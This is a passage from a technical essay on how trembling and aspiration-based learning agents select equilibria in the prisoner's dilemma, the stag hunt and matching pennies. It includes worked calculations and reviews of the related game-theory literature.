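For payoffs of 3, 2, 4 and 1, where g is only 4/3, this makes lasting cooperation doubtful at very low λ. The counterexample is much more convincing when defection pays only slightly more than mutual cooperation. At g = 1.8, mutual cooperation pays 3.6 and one-sided defection pays 3.8, and the simulated agents kept returning to cooperation at λ = 0.1.

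Even where learning agents eventually defect, they can take extremely long to do so. Xu and Zhao find that in price competition the time to reach the Nash price grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor γ, because trying a bad price can raise its estimated value. Suppose two firms with no costs both charge 1 and split a market of one unit. With γ = 0.9, each firm values charging 1 at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If one firm tries a price of 0.1, it earns only 0.1, but the update moves its estimate for that price towards 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, even though charging 0.1 forever would be worth at most 1.

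Firms that act on such an inflated estimate earn less than estimated and go back to higher prices. Each round corrects some estimates, but further exploration inflates them again, so the uniform exploration that starts the price cuts also delays their end. When Xu and Zhao prevented at least one firm from exploring unprofitable prices, the firms reached the Nash price in a reasonable time.

The theorem also requires exploration that treats actions roughly alike. Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent tries an action less often the further its estimate falls below the best one. At a temperature of 0.1, an action's weight relative to the best action is about 0.00005 if its estimate is 1 lower, and about 0.000000002 if it is 2 lower. If the agents' estimates for defection have become low enough, they may hardly ever try it.

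Xu and Zhao note that mutual cooperation can then be stochastically stable. They credit this result to Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (2024), which derives a formula for predicting from the learning rate and the payoffs whether agents learn to cooperate or defect. In other models with Boltzmann exploration, cooperation only looks stable. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes it as long-lived but temporary.

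A designer who wants defection, such as a marketplace operator, has a more direct remedy than exploration, which is to have agents update their estimates for every action, including the one they didn't take. Banchio and Mantegazza show that agents who update all their estimates at the same rate learn a dominant action whenever there is one. Xu and Zhao prove that agents who update their estimate for every action using the other agent's actual choice reach the Nash state even without exploring. Both results require an agent to know what it would have earned from the action it didn't take.

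### Agents that remember the last round

For the learners above, cooperation is never an equilibrium, and it lasts only because their estimates are wrong. Agents that can condition on past play are in a repeated game, where they can use strategies such as grim trigger, which cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the last round. Against grim trigger, an agent that defects gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while an agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round. With a discount factor of at least 1/2, cooperating is a best reply, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and the argument that trembles rule out profiles that are not equilibria doesn't apply to it.

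Trembles can still make grim trigger useless for sustaining cooperation. With λ = 0.01, one of two grim-trigger agents trembles to defection after about 100 steps on average. Both then defect until they tremble to cooperation on the same step, which takes about 40,000 steps on average.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers much faster. An agent using it cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise, so after a tremble both defect once and then cooperate again. But this also means that a deliberate defector is punished for only one round. With the payoffs above, a defector gets 4 and then 2, compared with 3 and 3 from cooperating. The totals are equal, so any discounting makes defection worthwhile, and win-stay, lose-shift isn't an equilibrium here.

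Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium when the payoff for mutual cooperation is high enough. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) uses payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 6 and 0 for one-sided defection. Ignoring trembles, defecting to get 6 and then 1 is no better than cooperating to get 4 twice once the discount factor reaches 2/3. In the paper, two Q-learners with λ = 0.01 take turns learning until their estimates settle. The paper concludes that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium of this process for sufficiently large discount factors.

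*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies an agent that plays against itself, so both sides share the same estimates. The experiments used g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.6, with 100 runs of 2,000 iterations for each combination of exploration rate and step size. No run reached cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2. Smaller exploration rates and smaller step sizes made cooperation more likely.

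Sharing estimates removes the asymmetries that can break up cooperation between separate learners. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) let two agents learn separately and hold λ and α constant. A strategy specifies an action for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, so there are 16 strategies and 256 strategy pairs. Because the agents never settle permanently on one pair, Meylahn and Schäfer measure how much time the agents spend on each.

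To predict whether cooperation or defection takes up more time, Meylahn and Schäfer compare win-stay, lose-shift with always defecting. For each, they look for the situation in which the estimates of the two actions are closest, since random fluctuations can most easily reverse the agent's preference there. The strategy with the larger gap in its weakest situation should last longer. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for the lone defector and S for the agent it exploits. Win-stay, lose-shift is then the more stable of the two if the discount factor exceeds

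2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − λ)(2(R − P) + λ(P + S − R − T))).

With the payoffs above and λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 2.8. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so defection should dominate. Raising the mutual-cooperation payoff to 3.5 and lowering the mutual-defection payoff to 1.5 would reduce the threshold to about 0.63.

They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with ten starting points each and 200 million periods per run. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 means perfect classification and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared. The tests used exploration rates of 0.1 to 0.2, because at lower rates many runs had not settled into stable time shares even after 200 million periods.

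## The stag hunt: which of two equilibria the trembles favour

The prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, so once trembles have excluded the other profiles there is only one place left to settle. The stag hunt has two pure equilibria:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together (A) but can each catch hares alone (B). At the mismatch (A, B), agent 1 would gain 3 by moving to B, and agent 2 would gain 2 by moving to A. For small steps, a single tremble takes over with probability 0.98 if agent 1 makes it and 0.68 if agent 2 does, so the agents soon leave the mismatch, as in the typewriter game. They reach (B, B) about 60% of the time and (A, A) otherwise. In the long run, the time they spend at each equilibrium depends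 on how easily trembles upset each one.

### Higher payoff or lower risk

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to rank equilibria in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does. Here (A, A) is payoff-dominant because it gives each agent 5, while the other equilibrium gives each agent 4.

In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. Deviating alone from (A, A) lowers an agent's payoff from 5 to 3, a loss of 2, and deviating alone from (B, B) lowers it from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. The products are 2 × 2 = 4 for (A, A) and 3 × 3 = 9 for (B, B), so (B, B) is risk-dominant.

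The same ranking follows from asking how sure an agent must be that the other will play A before it chooses A itself. If agent 2 plays A with probability q, agent 1 expects 1 + 4q from A and 4 − q from B, so A is better only if q exceeds 60%. An agent with no idea what the other will do would put q at 50%, so it should choose B.

In the typewriter game, (A, A) has both properties, and trembles favour it. In the stag hunt the two criteria disagree.

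### Why plain trembles favour the poorer equilibrium

The trembles favour (B, B), the safer equilibrium with the lower payoff, because it has the lowest total resistance. Leaving out the common factor 1/ε, the resistance method from the network section gives minimum totals of 0.78 for (B, B), 1.40 for (A, A) and 1.53 for each mismatch. The total for (B, B) is 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5. The total for (A, A) is 1/5 + 1/5 + 1, where the 1 comes from the move out of (B, B), which requires an agent to lock into an action with a payoff of only 1.

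These totals leave out retries, which changed the ranking in one of the earlier games, so the result needs a check. Suppose an agent has trembled from an action that pays u to one that pays less, u′. For each probability x of playing the new action, let θ be the positive solution of

x·e^(θu′(1−x)) + (1 − x)·e^(−θux) = 1.

For small ε, raising x by a small amount d multiplies the chance that the new action eventually takes over by about e^(θd/ε). A single tremble therefore takes over with a probability that shrinks like exp(−S/ε), where S is the integral of θ from x = 0 to x = 1. For the stag hunt this gives:

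| | Leaving (A, A) | Leaving (B, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff before and after the tremble | 5 and 3 | 4 and 1 |
| S | 0.26 | 1.41 |
| Chance that a tremble takes over, ε = 0.1 | about 9% | about 0.0003% |
| Average stay, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.001 | 11,000 steps | 300 million steps |

So (B, B) does win, and by a huge margin even at a fairly large step size.

Agents who never tremble can do better here. From even odds with ε = 0.1, they have an 8.3% chance of playing (A, A) at the first step and forever after, compared with 4.7% for (B, B). Trembles dislodge the pairs that locked into (A, A), and each agent in such a pair eventually loses 1 per step. Smaller steps would not have protected them. Without trembles, the mean-field equation for agent 1's probability p of playing A is

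dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5q − 3),

which is negative at even odds, so agents who follow it closely end up at (B, B) with or without trembles.

Chasparis concludes from his analysis of this class of games that, in a two-by-two game, only a risk-dominant equilibrium can be stochastically stable under plain trembles. This conclusion fails in a case that his proposition doesn't cover. If the payoff at (A, A) is raised from 5 to 7, an agent that deviates alone from (A, A) loses 4, so (A, A) is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. But the resistance totals, 1.29 for (A, A) and 0.73 for (B, B), favour (B, B). The calculation with retries gives the same result, with S = 0.37 for leaving (A, A) and 1.41 for leaving (B, B).

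Raising the payoff at (A, A) by any amount would not change this, because the second term in the equation for θ can't be negative, so S is at most π²/(6u′), or 0.55 when u′ = 3. The payoff after the tremble limits how hard an equilibrium is to leave. An agent that trembles away from (A, A) still earns 3, which reinforces B quite strongly, whereas one that trembles away from (B, B) earns only 1.

Adding 100 to every payoff in this modified game does reverse the result, although the best replies stay the same. The payoffs are then all of similar size, S is close to twice the loss divided by the square of the payoff level, and (A, A) becomes the harder equilibrium to leave. A designer who adds a constant to make payoffs positive may therefore also change which equilibrium the agents reach.

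### Mistakes in a population of best repliers

Economists had studied the same choice between equilibria with a different kind of learner. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) analysed a finite population in which successful strategies spread while mutations continually disturb this process. They found that the mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive in the long run. H. Peyton Young published a related analysis in the same year. In a simple version of these models, every agent plays against everyone else and chooses a best reply to what the others did in the previous period, except when it makes a mistake.

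Without mistakes, a population playing the stag hunt settles with everybody on A or everybody on B. Both are equilibria, so mistakes are needed only to select between them. Under Chasparis's rule, trembles must also move agents away from profiles that are not equilibria.

If 100 agents all play A and 39 of them then switch to B by mistake, each of the other 61 still sees 60 of its 99 opponents playing A. That is 60.6%, just above the threshold, so everyone plays A in the next period. With 40 mistakes, the 60 remaining A-players each see only 59 of 99 opponents playing A and switch to B. The 40 agents who made the mistakes each see 60 A-players and switch back to A. This leaves 60 agents on B, and one period later all 100 play B.

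Getting from all-B to all-A takes 61 mistakes. Sixty mistakes produce the same state as 40 mistakes from all-A, with 60 agents on A and 40 on B, and this state leads back to all-B.

These mistakes must happen in the same period, because agents would correct a smaller number in the next period. If mistakes are uniform trembles at rate λ, each agent picks the wrong action with probability λ/2. For small λ, the average time to leave all-A grows like λ^(−40) and the average time to leave all-B grows like λ^(−61). As λ goes to zero, the ratio of the second time to the first grows without limit, so the population spends nearly all its time at all-B, the risk-dominant equilibrium.

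The prediction is precise, but the waiting times are extremely long. At λ = 0.1, the population takes about 10²⁵ periods to leave all-A and about 10⁵² to leave all-B. Halving λ multiplies the shorter wait by about a trillion. If the population starts near all-A, the prediction is of little use for describing what its members will see in their lifetimes. Under Chasparis's rule with a fixed ε, the waits grow only like 1/λ, because a single tremble followed by a lucky streak is enough to leave an equilibrium.

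### Mistakes that depend on the situation

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) questions the assumption that mistakes are equally likely in every state. If mistakes are experiments, agents should make fewer of them when they are doing well. At all-A everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game and has no obvious reason to experiment, while at all-B an agent might experiment in the hope of reaching the better equilibrium.

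Their worked example is a stag hunt with different payoffs but the same 60% threshold, so its numbers also apply here. Suppose agents make mistakes at a rate proportional to λ when the population is on the B side of the threshold, and to λ^a when it is on the A side. Leaving all-A then takes a time of order λ^(−40a), while leaving all-B still takes a time of order λ^(−61). If a is greater than 61/40 = 1.525, all-A lasts longer and the prediction reverses. If a equals 1.525, the population spends a positive share of its time at each equilibrium. As the population grows, the critical value of a approaches 1.5.

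The difference in behaviour needn't be dramatic. At λ = 0.01, an exponent of 1.525 lowers the mistake rate on the A side to about 0.0009, which is plausible for people who are content with what they earn. At λ = 0.0001, however, the rate has to be about 126 times lower than on the B side, and this ratio keeps growing as λ goes to zero.

Their theorem applies to any finite process without mistakes. For any long-run distribution that such a process allows, we can choose small mistake rates that vary with the state and bring the long-run distribution with mistakes as close to it as we like. Every strict equilibrium is a resting state of the usual processes, so suitable mistake rates can select any strict equilibrium. The sharp predictions come from the assumption that all mistake rates go to zero equally fast.

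As Bergin and Lipman point out, multiplying the mistake rates by different constants would not change which equilibrium is selected in the limit. At realistic rates, though, the constants can matter a great deal. If the 100 agents tremble ten times less often on the A side, all-B is still selected in the limit, but all-A lasts longer for any λ between about 0.026 and the point where trembles stop being rare.

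The result is even more serious for Chasparis's rule, because its resting states include profiles that are not equilibria. One tremble is enough to start any move, so an exponent only slightly above 1 makes a difference. Suppose two agents in the typewriter game tremble at rate λ² at a mismatch and at rate λ otherwise. With ε fixed, they take a time of order 1/λ to move from an equilibrium to a mismatch, and a time of order 1/λ² to leave the mismatch. As λ goes to zero, they therefore spend nearly all their time at mismatches. To exclude non-Nash profiles, the tremble rate must not fall to zero faster at those profiles than elsewhere. Trembles that depend on an agent's own strategy meet this condition, because they reach the same rate λ at every pure profile.

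If agents experiment less when they earn more, this helps exclude the mismatches in the typewriter game, because they pay least. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would help sustain mutual cooperation, which pays both agents more than the equilibrium does. If the agents experimented at rate λ² at mutual cooperation and λ elsewhere, with ε fixed, they would end up cooperating nearly all the time.

### Costly mistakes, neighbours and laboratory subjects

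Bergin and Lipman wanted a model of why mistakes happen and did not claim that any particular pattern of mistakes was right. Several economists supplied such a model.

Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull supposed that agents can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, which requires effort. Agents then take more care where a mistake would reduce their payoff more, so mistake rates vary from state to state. But all the rates go to zero at comparable speeds as the effort required becomes small, and in two-by-two games the trembles still favour the risk-dominant equilibrium.

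Lawrence Blume studied agents who revise one at a time and make a mistake with a probability roughly proportional to exp(−loss/T), where T measures the amount of noise. In the stag hunt with 100 agents, the first agent to leave all-A loses 2 per game, and the loss shrinks steadily to zero by about the fortieth agent. These losses add up to 100 × 0.4 × 2/2 = 40. For agents leaving all-B, the losses start at 3 and reach zero at about the sixtieth agent, so they add up to 100 × 0.6 × 3/2 = 90. The ratio of 40 to 90 equals the ratio of the two products that define risk dominance. Mistakes that become less likely as the loss grows thus favour (B, B) by a wider margin than uniform mistakes, for which the counts were 40 and 61.

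Glenn Ellison addressed the problem of waiting times by letting agents play only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 agents are on a circle and each plays with the two next to it. An agent with one neighbour playing A and one playing B chooses B, because 50% A is below the threshold. Two adjacent agents who play B by mistake in the same period therefore keep each other on B, and B spreads by one agent per period in both directions, covering the circle after 49 periods. At λ = 0.01 such a pair appears about once in 400 periods, and other combinations of mistakes can also start the spread. The population can therefore leave all-A within a human lifetime, which it could not do when everyone played with everyone.

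Local interaction also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection. Leaving all-B on the circle takes at least 50 mistakes in the same period, and this number grows with the circle, while two mistakes are always enough to leave all-A. The exponent a would therefore have to be very large to reverse the prediction. In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Ákos Valentinyi proved in 2003 that, for a given pattern of state-dependent mistakes, local interaction games select the risk-dominant equilibrium once the population is large enough.

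Laboratory experiments show that people's mistakes are not uniform. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax (2016) analysed decisions in coordination games on networks and found that 96% were best replies to the neighbours' previous choices. The other 4%, the deviations, were rarer when they meant losing more payoff. Deviations also varied with subjects' recent payoffs, in ways that resemble trial and error, and some people deviated more than others.

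Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary (2016) found a different pattern in a large-population coordination game. Their subjects' deviations depended on the payoff from the best reply, but not on the payoff from the deviation. This is closer to what Bergin and Lipman had in mind, since people who can earn a lot without deviating may have less reason to experiment.

But even with this pattern, the trembles may not favour (A, A). Suppose the logarithm of the mistake rate falls in proportion to the best-reply payoff. As the population leaves all-A, this payoff falls from 5 to 3.4 and averages 4.2 over 40 agents, for a total of 168. As it leaves all-B, the payoff falls from 4 to 3.4 and averages 3.7 over 60 agents, for a total of 222. All-B is still harder to leave because leaving it takes so many more mistakes.

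These experiments can't completely settle the theoretical question, because they measure mistakes that happen a few per cent of the time, while Bergin and Lipman's result depends on how fast the rates of different mistakes go to zero relative to each other. They do suggest that uniform trembles describe people poorly. That matters less to an engineer who programs the agents and can choose their trembles.

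### Learners that compare payoffs with an aspiration

An engineer would usually prefer (A, A) to (B, B), and Chasparis designed his aspiration-based rule partly for that reason. The trembles remain uniform, but an agent reinforces an action less when the payoff is below the agent's aspiration level ρ, a slow running average of the agent's payoffs.

After receiving u, an agent changes its strategy vector by εφ(e − x) instead of εu(e − x), where

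- φ = u if u is at least ρ,
- φ = the larger of h and u − c(ρ − u) if u is below ρ.

Here h is a small positive number and c sets how harshly the agent treats a disappointment. The agent then moves its aspiration ρ a fraction εν of the way towards u. The factor ν has to go to zero as ε does, so that the aspiration changes more slowly than the strategy. If the aspiration changed quickly, an agent that had trembled to a worse action would soon get used to the lower payoff and reinforce that action fully.

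In his simulations, Chasparis used ε = ν = 0.06, h = λ = 0.04 and c = 30. With these settings, the agents respond to trembles as follows:

| Starting profile | Tremble | Payoff to an agent that trembled | Its aspiration | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | one agent to B | 3 | 5 | 0.04 |
| (A, A) | both agents to B | 4 | 5 | 0.04 |
| (B, B) | one agent to A | 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| (B, B) | both agents to A | 5 | 4 | 5 |

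The agent in the first row now raises its probability of B to 0.24%, compared with 18% under the plain rule. The agents strongly reinforce only one tremble, the joint move from (B, B) to (A, A).

### What the theorems promise

Chasparis proves two results about this rule. Both assume positive payoffs, small bounded noise in the payoff measurements, and h below the smallest payoff in the game. The first is that in every weakly acyclic game, only pure Nash equilibria can be stochastically stable as λ and then ε go to zero.

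Plain trembles already achieve this in the limit, by the argument in the network section, but at step sizes an engineer might use, they upset the equilibria fairly often. With aspirations and a small h, single trembles hardly ever upset them.

The second result concerns games with a payoff-dominant equilibrium, one at which every agent earns at least as much as at any other profile. If, from every non-Nash profile, some sequence of best replies by single agents leads to such an equilibrium, then only payoff-dominant equilibria can be stochastically stable. The stag hunt meets this condition because agent 2's best reply leads from (A, B) to (A, A), and agent 1's leads from (B, A) to (A, A). In each case the other agent's best reply leads to (B, B), but the condition requires only one sequence that reaches (A, A).

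The proof compares total resistances. Leaving either equilibrium now has a resistance of 1/h, apart from the factor 1/ε, because both kinds of single tremble disappoint the agent equally. These terms cancel, so the result depends only on the resistances of the improving moves, which total 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40 for (A, A) and 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45 for (B, B), a difference of 0.05.

These resistances leave out retries. Including them would make the resistances zero, and the two equilibria would tie. A finer calculation breaks the tie in favour of (A, A), because an agent that returns to its old action reinforces it by 5 at (A, A) but only by 4 at (B, B), which makes (A, A) slightly harder to leave. For h = 0.04, the difference in S is about 0.02, compared with a total of about 41. So the conclusion holds for the stag hunt, but the published proof does not establish it, and other games would need their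 own calculation.

### What the simulations show

Chasparis simulated this stag hunt under both rules, with and without noise, ten times for each of several run lengths. Under plain trembles, the agents rarely played (A, A). With aspirations, they played it more often as the runs got longer, and he says the frequency goes to 1. With λ = 0.04, the frequency cannot exceed about 96%, because each agent trembles to B on 2% of steps.

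The improvement is real, but single trembles can't have caused it in agents who had settled at (B, B). After the tremble, one agent would have to play A hundreds of times in a row while barely reinforcing it, and the chance of this is below 10⁻²⁵⁰ with these settings. The theorem takes λ to zero before anything else, so it counts only moves caused by single trembles. For agents that tremble 4% of the time, the last row of the table matters much more.

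When the agents are settled on (B, B), both tremble to A on the same step about once every 2,500 steps. Each then earns 5, is satisfied, and raises its probability of A to 30%. After that, a match reinforces the action they both played, while a mismatch disappoints both and barely changes their probabilities. By a rough calculation, about one in seven of these joint trembles ends with both agents settled on A, so they leave (B, B) after about 17,000 steps on average. Joint trembles to B don't draw the agents away from (A, A) in the same way, because agents used to earning 5 are disappointed by 4.

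This route is slower when trembles are rare, since the chance that both agents tremble at once is proportional to λ². At λ = 0.001, the two agents would need roughly 27 million steps. With more agents, several might have to tremble together for everyone to learn that a better equilibrium exists.

*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (Chasparis, 2018) analyses an earlier version of the rule. It treats steps with at most one tremble as normal play, and these joint trembles as the disturbance that moves agents between equilibria. In this version, a disappointing payoff multiplies the usual reinforcement by a factor that can be as low as h. In the limit as h and λ go to zero, the agents spend all their time at payoff-dominant equilibria, though the paper only sketches the proof of this last step.

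The 2018 simulation used the same stag hunt with ε = 0.0001, ν = 0.001 and λ = h = 0.01. Here ν is the full step size of the aspiration, so the aspiration moves faster than the strategy, whereas in the later design it moves more slowly. In the plots, the agents settle at (B, B) under the plain rule and at (A, A) under the rule with aspirations.

With steps this small, the mean-field equation explains both outcomes better than rare jumps between equilibria do, at least if the agents start near even odds. At even odds they earn 3.25 on average. Payoffs of 5 and 4 satisfy them, and payoffs of 3 and 1 disappoint them, so they learn almost only from matches. The equation becomes approximately

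dp/dt = p(1 − p)(9q − 4).

The threshold for A has dropped from 60% to 4/9, or about 44%. Even odds now exceed it, so the agents move towards (A, A). An agent that ignores disappointing payoffs hardly learns from being alone on A, so the risk of choosing A barely deters it.

### Trembling aspirations

Aspiration learning can also select the better equilibrium without a strategy vector. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) studies agents who repeat an action as long as its payoff is at least their aspiration level. Otherwise they try another action with a probability that grows with the shortfall. The random disturbances affect the aspiration levels, not the actions. An agent at (B, B) starts to experiment if its aspiration level rises above 4.

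Their example is this section's stag hunt with 1 subtracted from every payoff. They prove that in a broad class of coordination games, with any number of agents, the designer can make the share of time spent at payoff-dominant profiles as large as they like by changing the aspiration level slowly enough. In the network-formation game, this selects the wheel over the star.

Chasparis later returned to strategy vectors because they average out noise in the payoffs. The aspiration-based automata keep this advantage, but they adapt more slowly than the plain rule when the game changes. Suppose two agents have settled at (A, A) and every payoff from playing A then drops by 3, making B the better action. An agent that tries B while the other still plays A earns 3, which is more than the 2 it now gets from A but much less than the 5 it is used to. It won't reinforce B properly until its aspiration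 has fallen close to 3. With the 2025 settings, the aspiration closes about two thirds of the gap between the old and new payoffs in 280 steps, while an agent under the plain rule would start learning from its first tremble.

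## Matching pennies: trembles when the only equilibrium is mixed

The typewriter game, the network game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt all have a pure Nash equilibrium where the agents can settle. Matching pennies has none:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Agent 1 wins if the two actions match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, which keeps all payoffs positive. At every action profile, the loser would gain 1 by switching alone, so none of the four profiles is a Nash equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each agent plays A half of the time and earns 1.5 on average.

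### Nearly always at a non-Nash profile

Theorem 3.1, the result on pure strategy states, requires only positive payoffs, so it applies to matching pennies too. As λ goes to zero with ε fixed, the agents spend nearly all their time at pure profiles. Chasparis counts the exclusion of mixed strategies as an advance, but the only equilibrium in matching pennies is mixed, so it is excluded too.

Suppose the agents are at (A, A), where agent 2 loses. If agent 2 trembles to B, its payoff doubles, and for small ε, B replaces A as its usual action with a probability of about 0.80. Agent 1 is then losing, and eventually one of its trembles replaces its usual action too. The winner's trembles rarely do this, so the agents cycle from (A, A) to (A, B), (B, B), (B, A) and back to (A, A). At λ = 0.001, they stay at each profile for about 2,500 steps on average, and a full cycle takes about 10,000. The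 four profiles differ only in who is losing and how the actions are labelled, so the agents spend a quarter of the time at each.

The trembles keep the agents from settling permanently on any profile. They also make the outcome fairer, because each agent averages 1.5, whereas without trembles one agent would end up losing forever. But at almost every moment the agents are at a non-Nash profile. The exclusion argument for weakly acyclic games fails here because no sequence of improving moves reaches a pure equilibrium.

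The time averages, however, exactly match the mixed equilibrium, with each agent playing A half of the time and each profile occurring a quarter of the time. The agents still aren't randomising in any useful sense, because each repeats the same action for thousands of steps and an opponent who noticed could win nearly every round.

The match also depends on the symmetry of the payoffs. Suppose agent 1 gets 3 instead of 2 at (A, A). In the new equilibrium, agent 2 plays A only a third of the time, to stop agent 1 from exploiting the larger prize. With trembling learners, the larger prize raises from 0.80 to 0.94 the probability that agent 1's tremble at (B, A) takes over. For small ε, the agents therefore spend 22% of their time at (B, A) and 26% at each of the other profiles, so agent 2 plays A about 48% of the time, far above the equilibrium's 33%.

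### From circles to a spiral

All of this assumes that λ is much smaller than ε. For small steps, the mean-field equation gives a different picture. Without trembles it is the replicator equation, which depends only on payoff differences, so we can use the simpler payoffs of 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. If agent 1 plays A with probability p and agent 2 plays A with probability q,

- dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)
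- dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant along every solution, so the strategies circle the equilibrium forever without converging to it. Their average over a full loop equals the equilibrium.

This is a general weakness of the replicator equation. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, recall that when each agent has its own strategy vector, no mixed equilibrium can attract all the strategies near it, because the motion, suitably rescaled, preserves volume and so can't shrink a region of starting points to a single point. Learners with a fixed step size don't even keep circling, because random variation in their updates eventually carries them out to the pure profiles.

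The replicator–mutator equation adds a small pull towards even odds. The first equation gains the term μ(1/2 − p) and the second gains μ(1/2 − q), where μ is the mutation rate. Writing a = p − 1/2 and b = q − 1/2, we get, close to the centre,

- da/dt = −μa + b
- db/dt = −a − μb

The imaginary part of this system's eigenvalues gives the speed of rotation, and the real part gives the rate at which the distance from the centre grows or shrinks. Without mutation the eigenvalues are ±i, so the strategies only rotate, completing a loop every 2π ≈ 6.3 units of time. With mutation they are −μ ± i, so the strategies keep rotating but spiral inwards. For μ = 0.05, each loop reduces their distance from the centre by 27%.

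Any positive μ is enough, but a small one works slowly. At μ = 0.001 the distance halves only after about 110 loops, so over a few loops the path looks like a permanent cycle. Bauer and colleagues make the same point about biological populations, where short-term measurements may not distinguish a true cycle from a very slow spiral.

### Why mutation is not a tremble

A tremble changes the action that an agent plays, and it affects the strategy vector only through the payoff which that action then earns. The mutation term moves the strategy vector directly, at every step, whatever the agent has played. In the mean-field equation for two actions, trembles slow the replicator part by a factor of 1 − λ and add the term

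λ × (U_A + U_B)/2 × (U_A/(U_A + U_B) − p),

where U_A and U_B are the agent's expected payoffs from A and B. So trembles pull the strategy towards probabilities proportional to the payoffs, instead of towards even odds, and the pull is stronger when payoffs are larger.

In matching pennies, trembles make the agents' strategies spiral toward the mixed equilibrium if the agents' steps are small enough for the mean-field equation to hold. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the eigenvalues are −1.5λ ± i(1 − λ)/2, and their negative real part draws the spiral inward. Artificial barriers have the same effect because they amount to constant trembles.

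However, ε has to be very small to keep the agents close to the equilibrium. Random variation makes each strategy fluctuate around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about √(0.21ε/λ). To keep this just under 5 percentage points at λ = 0.01, ε has to be about 0.0001, and then the distance from the equilibrium takes about 460,000 steps to halve. The order in which ε and λ go to zero also matters more here than in any of the earlier games. If λ is much smaller than ε, the same agents sit at the pure profiles, as far from the equilibrium as they can get.

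Agents can also make mistakes in a third way, by crediting a payoff to the wrong action. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) use the Bush–Mosteller rule to derive equations for this kind of mistake, which they call multiplicative, and for direct mutation, which they call additive. Adding a constant to all payoffs changes only the multiplicative equation, where it can determine whether the equilibrium is stable. Trembles fit neither description exactly, but their effect also depends on payoff levels.

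The differences disappear in the limit if we add a constant C to every payoff, set λ = μ/C, and let C grow. The pull from trembling then approaches μ(1/2 − p). Bauer and colleagues use a limit of this kind to derive their mutation term from errors in reproduction. This limit isn't practical for trembling agents, since ε has to shrink as the payoffs grow.

### A rest point beside the equilibrium

The symmetric game hides the main cost of mutation, because the pull towards even odds happens to be a pull towards the equilibrium. Bauer, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games*, therefore moved the equilibrium away from the centre in their two-player experiments, so that learners couldn't find it by coincidence. Their version of matching pennies has these payoffs:

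| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1, −2.3 | −2.3, 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −0.4, 1 | 1, −0.4 |

In equilibrium, agent 1 plays A with probability 14/47 and agent 2 plays A with probability 33/47. Solving the replicator–mutator equation, with a pull towards even odds, gives these rest points:

| Mutation rate μ | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 2 plays A | Largest gain from switching alone |
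|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the equilibrium) | 29.8% | 70.2% | 0 |
| 1/40 | 29.3% | 69.7% | 0.007 |
| 1/20 | 28.8% | 69.1% | 0.015 |
| 1 | 29.9% | 49.8% | 0.29 |

At the two smaller rates, agent 1 has moved slightly away from even odds, even though mutation pulls it towards them. This happens because an agent is at rest only when a difference in payoff between A and B balances the pull, and that difference depends on how the other agent plays. Mutation pulls agent 1 towards A, so B must give agent 1 a slightly higher payoff, which requires agent 2 to play A less. Agent 2's balance likewise requires agent 1 to play A less.

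So if only agent 1 mutates, it ends up at exactly 14/47 and only agent 2 is displaced. One mutating agent is also enough to produce the spiral. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise find that in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, strategies can move chaotically when neither player makes mistakes, but additive mistakes by just one player make the equilibrium stable. *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (2025) studies unequal perturbation in bilinear saddle-point problems, which include two-player zero-sum games.

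Bauer and colleagues prove a simple bound on the displacement. At a rest point, an action s that the agent plays with probability x_s satisfies

x_s(U_s − average payoff) = μ(x_s − c_s),

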